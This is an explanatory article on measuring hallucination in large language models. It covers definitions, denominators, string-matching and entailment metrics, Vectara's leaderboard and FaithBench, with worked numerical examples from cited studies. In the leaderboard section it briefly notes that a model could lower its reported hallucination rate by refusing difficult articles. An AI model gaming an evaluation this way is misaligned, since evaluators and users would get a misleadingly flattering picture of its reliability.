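# How AI hallucination is measured, and how the choice of measure changes the conclusions

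## What has to be decided before hallucinations can be counted

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by predicting one word after another, and its prose is fluent whether or not the content is right. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer.

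The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a perception with no outside cause. Researchers in machine translation borrowed it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how it then spread to summaries that add things to an article, and later to almost any fluent falsehood. A survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, covers all these uses by defining hallucination as fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks outside support. The "or" matters because either fault alone is enough for text to count. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen bibliographic databases for definitions and found no consistent usage, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

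Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, read 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 agreed that a hallucination differs from an answer that admits uncertainty, but only four said their own work had kept the two apart. Two papers can therefore both report a "hallucination rate" and count correctly, yet measure different things.

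### Factuality and faithfulness

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if a given source text supports it, so it can be one without being the other.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, have a real case of a true statement without support. A BBC article described Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The year of the election appeared nowhere in the article, yet one system's summary mentioned the "2016 London mayoral election". The year was right, and the model can only have got it from somewhere else. (The same summary renamed the candidate Zac Goldwin, which was neither true nor faithful.)

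A true answer can still count as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document, "Mars" is faithful to the document, though false. *HalluLens* counts the true answer, "Paris", as a hallucination because it is unfaithful to the document.

How far the two counts diverge depends on the model. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark unsupported passages in summaries of 500 articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained some, and over 90% of the material the models added from outside the article was also false. For those systems, checking these additions against the article or against the world gave similar counts. But the models with the most prior training added true material more often than the others, so the gap will probably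 widen as models learn more about the world.

*HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta, uses a third definition. Bang and colleagues call an output a hallucination when it is inconsistent with the model's input or training data. They treat factual errors, which are outputs that are wrong according to an outside authority, as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks, in late 2024, about the latest Summer Olympics. If the model answers Tokyo, 2021, that is a factual error, since Paris had hosted the games by then. It is not a hallucination under their definition, because it agrees with the training data.

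Under this definition, nobody has to settle what is true in the world, but outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data. It also uses invented things that no training data should contain, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Most of its checking therefore compares answers with Wikipedia, much as a factuality test would.

### The choices behind a rate

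Kalai and colleagues avoid the disputes over definition. They divide all plausible texts into an abstract set of errors and a set of valid responses, and prove theorems that hold wherever the boundary falls. But anyone who wants to count hallucinations has to decide where that boundary is.

Evaluators first have to choose a reference to check answers against, such as a stored answer, a source document or the web. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state its reference and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Some tasks barely have a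 reference. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, points out that an essay has no input to check it against, and that in a political essay it may be unclear who could say what is objectively true. Even good references contain mistakes. SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, stores one answer per question, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, estimate that about 3% of its items are faulty.

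The unit of counting also has to be chosen. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It names Haruki Murakami and adds that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The remark about the novels is true, but Jon Fosse won the prize. The model's one answer therefore counts as a hallucination, but only one of its two claims (single checkable statements) does. Kim and colleagues use the question as the unit, and recommend asking the model each question in about ten different wordings before labeling it. If no wording produces the right answer and one produces "I don't know", they don't count the question as a hallucination, even if the model's first answer was confident and false.

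Whatever unit is chosen, a plain count gives serious and minor errors the same weight. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) compares two errors in a summary of a medical consultation, a false report that the patient was vomiting and a false report that the patient's wife was. Only the first is likely to affect treatment.

Researchers must also decide how to apply the labels. They can use a rule that looks for matching words, an entailment model (trained to detect whether one text follows from another), a judge model (a language model prompted to grade answers) or a person. The choice of categories matters as much as the choice of grader. Van Deemter gives the example of a system that receives data about a cheap Italian restaurant and outputs "an affordable Norwegian restaurant". Under one published scheme, this is a hallucination plus an omission. Under another,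 it is an intrinsic hallucination, meaning that it contradicts the source. A third, on van Deemter's reading, has no label for it. Schemes also differ on answers that nobody can verify. In the short-question part of *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues count these as hallucinations because every question there has an answer. Liu and colleagues would mark an uncheckable claim "unknown" and not automatically count it as a hallucination.

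Graders need separate rules for abstentions, where the model declines to answer or admits not knowing, and for answers that are nearly right. Wei and colleagues grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions, adds "partially correct". For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The stored answer is 24.8, and "25" is graded partially correct.

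Hedged answers are harder to classify. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. Wei and colleagues' rules mark a response as incorrect if it names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure". Kim and colleagues class low-confidence answers as expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination, so the same hedge can raise the hallucination rate under the first rule but not the second.

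### One hundred answers

The last choice is the denominator. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 60 right, 5 partly right and 15 wrong, and declines to answer the other 20.

In their own experiment, Kalai and colleagues define "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all questions, which gives 15% in this example. Bang and colleagues divide by attempts only, and *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, also excludes abstentions from the denominator for one of its two rates. With 80 attempts, the rate is 18.75%. Jackson and colleagues divide by all responses that were not fully right. There are 40 of these, so the rate is 37.5%. A study that counts abstentions as hallucinations would add the 20 abstentions to the 15 wrong answers and report 35% of all questions. Counting partly right answers as wrong would raise the rate from 15% to 20% of all questions,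 or from 18.75% to 25% of attempts.

These measures can move in opposite directions, so they are not just different scales for one quantity. For example, a model might start declining ten questions it used to answer correctly, with nothing else changing.

| Rate | 60 right, 5 partly right, 15 wrong, 20 declined | 50 right, 5 partly right, 15 wrong, 30 declined |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, out of all questions | 15% | 15% |
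| Wrong, out of attempts | 18.75% | 21.4% |
| Wrong, out of responses not fully right | 37.5% | 30% |
| Wrong or declined, out of all questions | 35% | 45% |

The model now gives ten fewer correct answers and makes the same errors as before. Its hallucination rate has stayed the same, risen or fallen, depending on the denominator.

Real models show the effect too. On the short questions in *HalluLens*, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, declined to answer 83% of the time and was wrong in 48% of its attempts. GPT-4o declined 4% of the time and was wrong in 45% of its attempts. GPT-4o looks slightly better when only attempts are counted, but it gave wrong answers to about 43% of all questions, compared with about 8% for Llama.

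### Models, detectors and mitigations

Most published rankings put models in order, as Jackson and colleagues do with 36 of them. For this a rate per model is enough.

A detector scores each answer for how likely it is to be hallucinated. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 candidate detectors. Some use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, and others use how much its answers vary when it answers the same question several times. A good detector gives high scores to the hallucinated answers, regardless of how many there are. To test one, researchers therefore need a label for every answer, not just the overall hallucination rate.

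Mitigations are changes to training, prompting or decoding (the procedure that picks each next word) meant to reduce hallucination. They are tested by comparing the same model with and without the change. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple one on SimpleQA, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention.

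### The statistics

In the earlier example, 15 of the 80 attempted answers were wrong. If a detector flags 20 of the 80, and 12 of those are wrong, its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its recall is the share of wrong answers that it caught, 12 out of 15, or 80%. A detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall but poor precision. Researchers also apply both terms to a model's own claims, where precision is the share of its claims that the reference supports.

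AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike precision and recall, it doesn't depend on where one sets the threshold for a flag. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

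Cohen's kappa measures how well two graders agree, after correcting for chance. The correction matters because hallucinations are often the rarer label, and two graders who both mark most answers as fine will often agree by chance. If two graders each mark 20 of 100 answers as hallucinated, they would be expected to agree on about 68 by chance. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is the 22 agreements above chance divided by the 32 possible above chance, or about 0.69. Kim and colleagues use kappa to justify their ten rewordings, since labels from ten agreed with labels from a full set of thirty at a kappa of about 0.8.

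Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same things agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for a complete reversal. Suppose one measure ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. The four models form six pairs, and the measures agree on the order of five. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divides by the number of pairs, giving 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient is based on how far each model moves between the rankings and gives 0.8, so readers need to know which coefficient a paper reports. Agnimo and colleagues use Kendall's tau to see whether a ranking of detectors on one test holds on another. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, use Spearman's coefficient to compare hallucination metrics with each other and mostly find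 weak agreement.

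## String matching against a reference answer

The easiest way to label an answer as right or wrong is to store a correct answer in advance and have a program compare the two. This was the standard method in question-answering research until about 2023, and researchers who test hallucination detectors kept using it after that.

### Exact match and token F1

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles and two scores that later researchers applied to many other tests. The stricter score, exact match, counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one of the reference answers after a program removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" from both. Most versions also ignore capitalization.

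Even people do badly on exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues had several people answer each question, then scored one person's answers against the others'. Only 77.0% matched, mostly because people differed over how many words to include. For example, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough".

Token F1 gives partial credit in such cases. It treats each text as a collection of words (tokens) in no particular order. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the stored answer, and recall is the share of the stored answer's words that occur in the answer. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For "monsoon trough" against the longer version, precision is 1, recall is 2/4 (the program drops "the") and F1 is 0.67. People scored 86.8% on this measure. Since word order doesn't count,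 "France beat Brazil" gets full marks against "Brazil beat France".

### ROUGE-L by hand

ROUGE-L does take word order into account. Chin-Yew Lin published the ROUGE scores in 2004 to compare automatic summaries with human ones, and other researchers later used them to label short answers. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Precision is the length of this subsequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the stored answer. F1 is then twice its length divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

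*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, includes the example question of how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* has. The right answer is 24. Suppose the stored answer is "24 episodes in total" instead of the original "24 episodes", and three models reply as follows.

| Answer | Longest common subsequence | Precision | Recall | F1 | Label at 0.3 | Label at 0.5 |
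|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24" | 24 | 1/1 | 1/4 | 0.40 | right | hallucinated |
| "The fourteenth season of the show ran for a total of 24 episodes" | 24 episodes | 2/13 | 2/4 | 0.24 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| "23 episodes in total" | episodes in total | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | right | right |

The long sentence also contains "total", but it comes before "24 episodes" and so can't extend the subsequence. With a cut-off of 0.3, two of the three labels are wrong, and with 0.5 all of them are. No other cut-off would separate right from wrong, because the wrong answer has the highest score. Shortening the stored answer to "24" would help, because the wrong answer would then score 0 and the short right one 1. But the long sentence would fall to 0.14, so the cut-off would have to be very low.

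### Choosing a cut-off

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the cut-offs used in earlier studies of detectors. Four studies cut ROUGE-L at 0.5, and two tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. One of the four also used a similarity score for whole sentences, with a cut-off of 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, used 0.3 for token F1. *The Illusion of Progress* cites that paper for its own cut-off of 0.3, but applies it to ROUGE-L. The two scores aren't interchangeable. The long sentence in the table has a token F1 of 0.43, because token F1 counts "total" and ignores the articles, so with a cut-off of 0.3 it would pass under token F1 but fail under ROUGE-L.

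No single cut-off suits every test, because a right answer's score depends on both its own length and the length of the stored answer. If a right answer of *m* words contains the whole stored answer of *n* words, its ROUGE-L F1 is 2*n*/(*m* + *n*). With a one-word stored answer, the model's answer can have at most three words to reach 0.5 and at most five to reach 0.3. With a four-word stored answer, the limits are 12 and 22. A cut-off chosen on one set of questions will therefore be too strict on another with shorter stored answers, and it will penalize models that give longer answers more than those that give shorter ones.

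Santilli and colleagues compared labels at different cut-offs with human judgments on three sets of questions. The best cut-off differed between sets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen cut-off could give almost every answer the same label. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. Because these errors depend on answer length, they also distort the ranking of any detector whose scores depend on length.

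One way to avoid the length problem is to use ROUGE-L recall alone, without precision. Santilli and colleagues tried this with a cut-off of 1.0, so every word of the stored answer had to appear in the response, in the same order. This doesn't penalize extra words, but it doesn't penalize extra guesses either, so "22, 23 or 24 episodes in total" would pass.

String matching also counts abstentions as hallucinations unless someone filters them out first. "I don't know" has no words in common with a reference answer such as "24 episodes in total", so it scores 0, the same as a completely wrong answer. Abstentions can be numerous. When *The Illusion of Progress* included example answers in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 692 of 3,610 questions drawn from Google searches.

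### Comparing embeddings instead of words

Word overlap also misses synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out that when the reference is "people like foreign cars", older metrics give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead uses BERT, an early language model, to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers reflecting the token's meaning in its context. It finds the most similar answer token for each reference token and averages these similarities to get recall. Precision works the same way starting from the answer's tokens, and F1 combines the two.

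Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, where it generally followed human ratings more closely than older scores did. They did not test whether it separates true answers from false ones, which it probably does poorly. "23" and "24" occur in much the same contexts, so their embeddings should be similar, and an answer with the wrong episode count should still score well. Padding still lowers precision. *The Illusion of Progress* compared BERTScore and ROUGE with a judge model's labels, using two models with and without example answers in the prompt. BERTScore did worse than ROUGE in all four cases. For Llama without examples, the AUROC was 0.77 for BERTScore and 0.88 for ROUGE.

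BERTScore also needs a cut-off, and an intuitive one can be badly off because raw scores fall in a narrow part of the possible range. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores so that random pairs of sentences average 0. Santilli and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.8 agreed best with human graders. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, chose 0.5 as the most natural value. They also put the question in front of both texts before comparing them, which guarantees considerable similarity, so 0.5 was probably much too lenient.

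### Grading the same answers by hand

String matching has always rejected some correct answers. This would matter less if it affected every system equally, because their ranking would stay the same. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked whether it does affect them equally in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*.

They drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open, the set of Google searches mentioned above, and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten looked up passages in Wikipedia and were trained to give short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which answered without looking anything up. One was given only the question, and the other was first given 64 sample questions with answers. Two of the researchers graded all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they could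 search the web for evidence. A third person settled the 202 answers on which they disagreed.

| System | Exact match | Human grading |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% (11th) | 75.8% (1st) |
| EMDR² | 53.2% (1st) | 73.1% (tied 2nd) |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% (2nd) | 71.4% (tied 4th) |
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% (12th) | 71.4% (tied 4th) |
| EviGen | 51.8% (3rd) | 67.1% (8th) |
| DPR | 45.9% (10th) | 58.8% (12th) |

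When human grading replaced exact match, InstructGPT without examples rose from last place to a tie for fourth, and its accuracy increased by almost 59 points. Kendall's tau between exact match and human grading was only 0.23, and token F1 did little better at 0.37. InstructGPT with examples moved into first place, but that position is not very secure because it led EMDR² by only about eight questions. The rise of the version without examples is far too large to be chance.

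Most of the misranking came from the two language models. The twelve systems form 66 pairs, and in Kamalloo and colleagues' scores the two methods rank 24 of those pairs in opposite orders. InstructGPT is in 17 of the 24. Among the ten older systems, tau is about 0.64. Exact match ranked systems tolerably well when they all answered in the same terse style, but it became unreliable once some of them wrote sentences.

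Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 answers that the graders accepted and exact match rejected. Half expressed the reference answer in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Some contained the reference answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", where the reference answer was "1995". About a fifth answered questions with several acceptable answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference answer. In another 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong. For example, the dataset lists K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but Kamalloo and colleagues say the answer should be Mestizos.

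The choice of score can also change whether a mitigation seems to work. The 64 examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match accuracy by 21 points but its accuracy under human grading by only 4, so most of the apparent gain was in format. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a case where two scores moved in opposite directions. When the small model Mistral-7B saw a few examples before answering the NQ-Open questions, its accuracy rose from 7.8% to 20.9% under ROUGE-L but fell from 39.0% to 35.8% under a judge model. A researcher using ROUGE-L would have concluded that examples greatly reduce hallucination.

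### What replaced it, and where it still works

Judge models have since replaced string matching in much of this work. In SimpleQA, for example, the judge is given the question, the stored answer and the response, and grades whether the response is right. The response is still compared with the stored answer, but the result no longer depends on wording. Santilli and colleagues also recommend judge models for testing hallucination detectors, provided that researchers first check the judge against human labels on the same task. In 2023 Kamalloo and colleagues saw no substitute for human graders, because the judges they tried accepted some long answers containing invented details.

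String matching is still adequate where a right answer can take only a few forms. Wang and colleagues graded five systems' answers to two sets of questions by hand. For the four that were chatbots or language models, the matching rule was looser than exact match and accepted any response that contained a stored answer. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, matching agreed with the human graders on about 90% to 92% of answers and ranked all five systems in the same order. On Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, agreement ranged from 80% to 90%, and the order of one pair changed. Matching put an older retrieval system just ahead of ChatGPT-3.5, while the graders put ChatGPT-3.5 four points ahead. Quiz questions probably suit matching because their answers tend to be names with a standard form.

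Test designers can also allow for variants of the correct answer in advance. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their experiment on 444 older questions whose answers are regular expressions, patterns that can accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960". Matching still gave scores about 10 points lower on average than people did, but it ranked the seven systems much as people did, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT.

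String matching is most reliable when the task fixes the answer's format, as with a multiple-choice letter, a year or a product code. The prompt has to state the format, and a model will lose points for not following it as well as for wrong answers. Numbers need an agreed tolerance, or "25" will be marked wrong when the reference answer is "24.8".

String matching works particularly well for identifiers because a near miss is still an error. A DOI is the permanent code that a publisher assigns to an article, and one wrong digit makes it point to another article or to none. To check whether a model has invented a citation, a program can look up the DOI in a registry and compare the title and authors with those the model gave. This comparison is necessary because a model can attach a real DOI to an imaginary paper, but it needs to allow for missing subtitles and abbreviated names. A successful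 match shows that the cited paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

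## Entailment models that compare an answer with a source

To check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, a program has to compare what the two texts mean. Researchers usually treat this as natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and classifies the hypothesis as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it, or neutral. Suppose the premise is "The museum closed at noon on Friday because of a flood". The hypothesis "The museum closed on Friday" is entailed, because anyone who accepts the premise has to accept it too. "The museum stayed open all Friday" is contradicted. "The flood damaged several paintings" is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise.

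The model usually gives each of the three labels a probability. To measure faithfulness, evaluators use the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and take the probability of entailment as the score. A true answer that the source contradicts should therefore get a low score.

### From sentence pairs to one score

Early hallucination detectors relied heavily on NLI models, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). These models had learned mostly from pairs of single sentences and did badly when the premise was a whole article. SummaC (Laban and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits both the source and the summary into sentences and scores every pair. Its simpler version takes each summary sentence's highest entailment score from any source sentence, then averages these to score the summary.

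Here is how that might go for a source of three sentences and a summary of three, with invented scores.

| Source sentence | "The company makes bicycle parts." | "Lopez became chief executive in 2019." | "Lopez studied engineering." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lopez joined the company in 2015." | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| "She became chief executive four years later." | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| "The company makes bicycle parts in Leeds." | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
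| Highest score | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The average is 0.44, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the summary counts as hallucinated. That label is correct, because the source contains nothing about engineering. But the sentence about 2019 does follow from the source, and it scores only 0.30 because no single source sentence contains both the year and the promotion. If that sentence were the whole summary, it would be wrongly counted as hallucinated.

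Averaging can also hide an invented sentence. If nine sentences of a summary score 0.95 and an invented tenth scores 0.05, the average is 0.86. Taking the lowest score instead would catch the invention, but it would also reject any summary containing a sentence like the one about 2019. SummaC's other version keeps the averaging but no longer takes each summary sentence's highest score. It uses a small trained layer to combine all the scores the sentence received, so one stray high score matters less.

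AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) compares each summary sentence with source chunks of a few hundred words instead of single source sentences. Its model was trained on several related tasks, not only NLI. The two facts about Lopez would probably fall in the same chunk, but facts from distant parts of a long report would not.

HHEM, Vectara's detector, can take the whole source and the whole summary at once. It returns one score, from 0 for a summary with no support to 1 for one with full support, as Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* explains. There are then no separate scores to combine, but the model has to detect a single unsupported detail among many supported ones.

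Tamber and colleagues tested whether splitting summaries into separate claims helps, by running the same detectors both ways on four sets of summaries that people had labeled. The larger version of AlignScore did much better with claims on two of the sets and about the same on the others. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger detector trained partly on synthetic errors, did worse with claims on three of the four. The better choice therefore depends on the detector.

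### Long sources and neutral statements

A method that compares a statement with each source sentence and keeps the highest score is more likely to accept an invented statement when the source is long. Suppose each irrelevant sentence has a 0.1% chance of scoring high by accident. An invented statement then has about a 2% chance of appearing supported if the source has 20 sentences, and about a 63% chance if it has 1,000. Detectors that process the whole source at once avoid this problem, but they need to handle very long inputs.

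Even in short texts, it can be unclear whether the source entails an inference. If an article reports that ten runners started a race and three dropped out, a summary might state that seven finished. Most readers would accept this, although it doesn't strictly follow, because a runner could have been disqualified. An NLI model could reasonably label the statement either "entailed" or "neutral".

True additions are even harder for an entailment model to judge. The BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination did not give the year of the London mayoral election, so a summary that adds the correct year, 2016, is neutral with respect to the article, and so is one that adds 2012. The model can't tell from the article which year is right.

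A statement that contradicts the source is unfaithful under any rule, but the neutral label covers inventions, sensible inferences and correct background knowledge. If 5 of 100 summaries contradict their source and another 10 contain only neutral additions, the hallucination rate is 5% when only contradictions count and 15% when neutral additions count too. Vectara's HHEM has no neutral label. Vectara defines a hallucinated response as one that the source does not support, so its rule corresponds to the 15% rate.

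### How Vectara's leaderboard computes its rate

Vectara, which sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents, has ranked language models by hallucination rate since 2023. It asks each model to summarize a set of articles and scores the summaries with HHEM. Vectara defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. The ranking includes Vectara's own model, Mockingbird 2 Echo, which came fifth in August 2025.

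Each summary passes or fails as a whole, so one unsupported detail counts as much as five, and longer summaries have more chances to fail. If every sentence had a 1% chance of being unsupported, a three-sentence summary would fail 3.0% of the time and a six-sentence one 5.9%. In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Claude Sonnet 4's summaries averaged 116 words and had a hallucination rate of 4.5%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 65 words and had a rate of 0.7%. Length explains at most part of such a gap, since summaries by Flan-T5-large, an old Google model, averaged only 21 words and still had a rate of 18.3%.

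Vectara doesn't count refusals as hallucinations and reports them separately through an "answer rate". According to Tamber and colleagues, the original leaderboard treated any response of five words or fewer as a refusal. A correct but extremely short summary would presumably have lowered the answer rate too. The current prompt tells models to reply "I am unable to summarize this text" when they can't do the task, which is seven words, so Vectara must now need another test.

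The set of documents used to calculate the rates has also changed. Until August 2025, Vectara computed every rate on the 831 of its 1,000 documents that all the models had summarized. This gave the models identical tests, but let one model's refusals change another's score. In an early edition of Vectara's *hallucination leaderboard*, GPT-4 Turbo looked comparable to GPT-4 on the shared documents, but was about 0.3% worse on the full set, which both had summarized.

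The current leaderboard calculates each model's hallucination rate over only the articles that model summarized. Vectara acknowledges that a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, and its main chart at launch included only models with an answer rate of at least 95%. A model that meets this threshold could still lower its rate considerably. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 80 of 1,000 summaries, a rate of 8%. If it refused 50 of those 80 articles and summarized the rest, its rate would fall to 30 out of 950, or 3.2%. A real model's refusals are unlikely to match its hallucinations so closely, but readers need to consider the answer rate alongside the hallucination rate.

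### What happened when the dataset changed

By 2025 the leading models' scores were too close for the old test to separate them. In August, Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B ranked first with a hallucination rate of 0.6%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting ranked thirteenth with 1.4%. Across 831 documents, that difference is about seven summaries.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the 1,000 mostly short news articles with more than 7,700 texts, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new texts cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as high complexity, including a technical manual for a processor. Hallucination rates rose sharply for some models and hardly at all for others.

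| Model | Old dataset, August 2025 | New dataset, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not yet released | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, ranked 44th on the old leaderboard. On the new one, it led the models that Vectara discussed at launch. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was slightly ahead of Flash-Lite on the old leaderboard but far behind it on the new one.

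Vectara attributes the higher rates to a harder dataset, which is probably a large part of the explanation, but it also changed the scoring model and the prompt. The old leaderboard used HHEM-2.1, while the current one uses HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a description of the project as it stood in May 2026. The new prompt forbids models to infer anything or use their own knowledge, and it limits summaries to 20% of the length of the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which can reason at length before answering, had rates above 10%. They may draw more inferences from a text than simpler models do, and HHEM may score some reasonable inferences as unsupported. Vectara's published rates don't distinguish such inferences from fabrication.

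Vectara found that hallucination rates were generally higher for longer articles, but this effect is ambiguous too. Models may well make more mistakes when they read more, but the 20% limit also lets them write more, up to 4,800 words for a text of 24,000. HHEM might also be less accurate on long inputs. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Vectara keeps the dataset private to stop developers from tuning their models to it.

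### What people found in the difficult summaries

The original leaderboard did allow a check by people. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Vectara, treats the summaries on which automatic detectors disagree as the most useful to label. The team compared the outputs of five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open (the public version of HHEM) and two OpenAI models used as judges, and looked for articles where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of ten models' summaries. After the team removed noisy articles, 75 remained, with 750 summaries written by models from 2024 or earlier.

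Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages. At least two worked on every summary. Instead of a single "hallucinated" label, they had three:

- *Unwanted* passages contradict the article, or are neither supported by it nor true.
- *Benign* passages go beyond the article, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them.
- *Questionable* passages are ones that people might reasonably classify either way.

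Each summary then received the worst label given to any passage in it. Even specialists often missed things or disagreed. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders. When annotators worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.75 for telling unwanted summaries from consistent ones, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign summaries counted as consistent.

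The labels show how much the treatment of neutral statements matters. Here are five of the ten models, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1st) | 53.3% (tied 1st) | 66.7% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2nd) | 53.3% (tied 1st) | 61.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (tied 3rd) | 61.3% (4th) | 82.7% (7th) |
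| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6th) | 64.0% (5th) | 69.3% (4th) |
| Command R | 68.0% (8th) | 84.0% (10th) | 92.0% (10th) |

These rates are high because the articles were chosen to be difficult, and they don't estimate how often the models hallucinate in general. The differences between columns are more informative. In 16 of Claude's 75 summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition, compared with six of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Claude does poorly in the last column, which suits readers who want a summary to contain only what is in the article, but it ranks near the top for readers who mainly want to avoid false information. Only seven of the 45 pairs among the ten models change order between the first column and the last, and three of those include Claude. Bao and colleagues also found the order broadly similar to that of Vectara's leaderboard at the time.

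### How well the detectors did

Bao and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of acceptable summaries that a detector passes. Guessing or giving every summary the same label scores 50%. The best method, in which GPT-4o checked each claim in a summary separately, reached 62.3%. HHEM-2.1-Open and the larger version of AlignScore both reached 52.0%.

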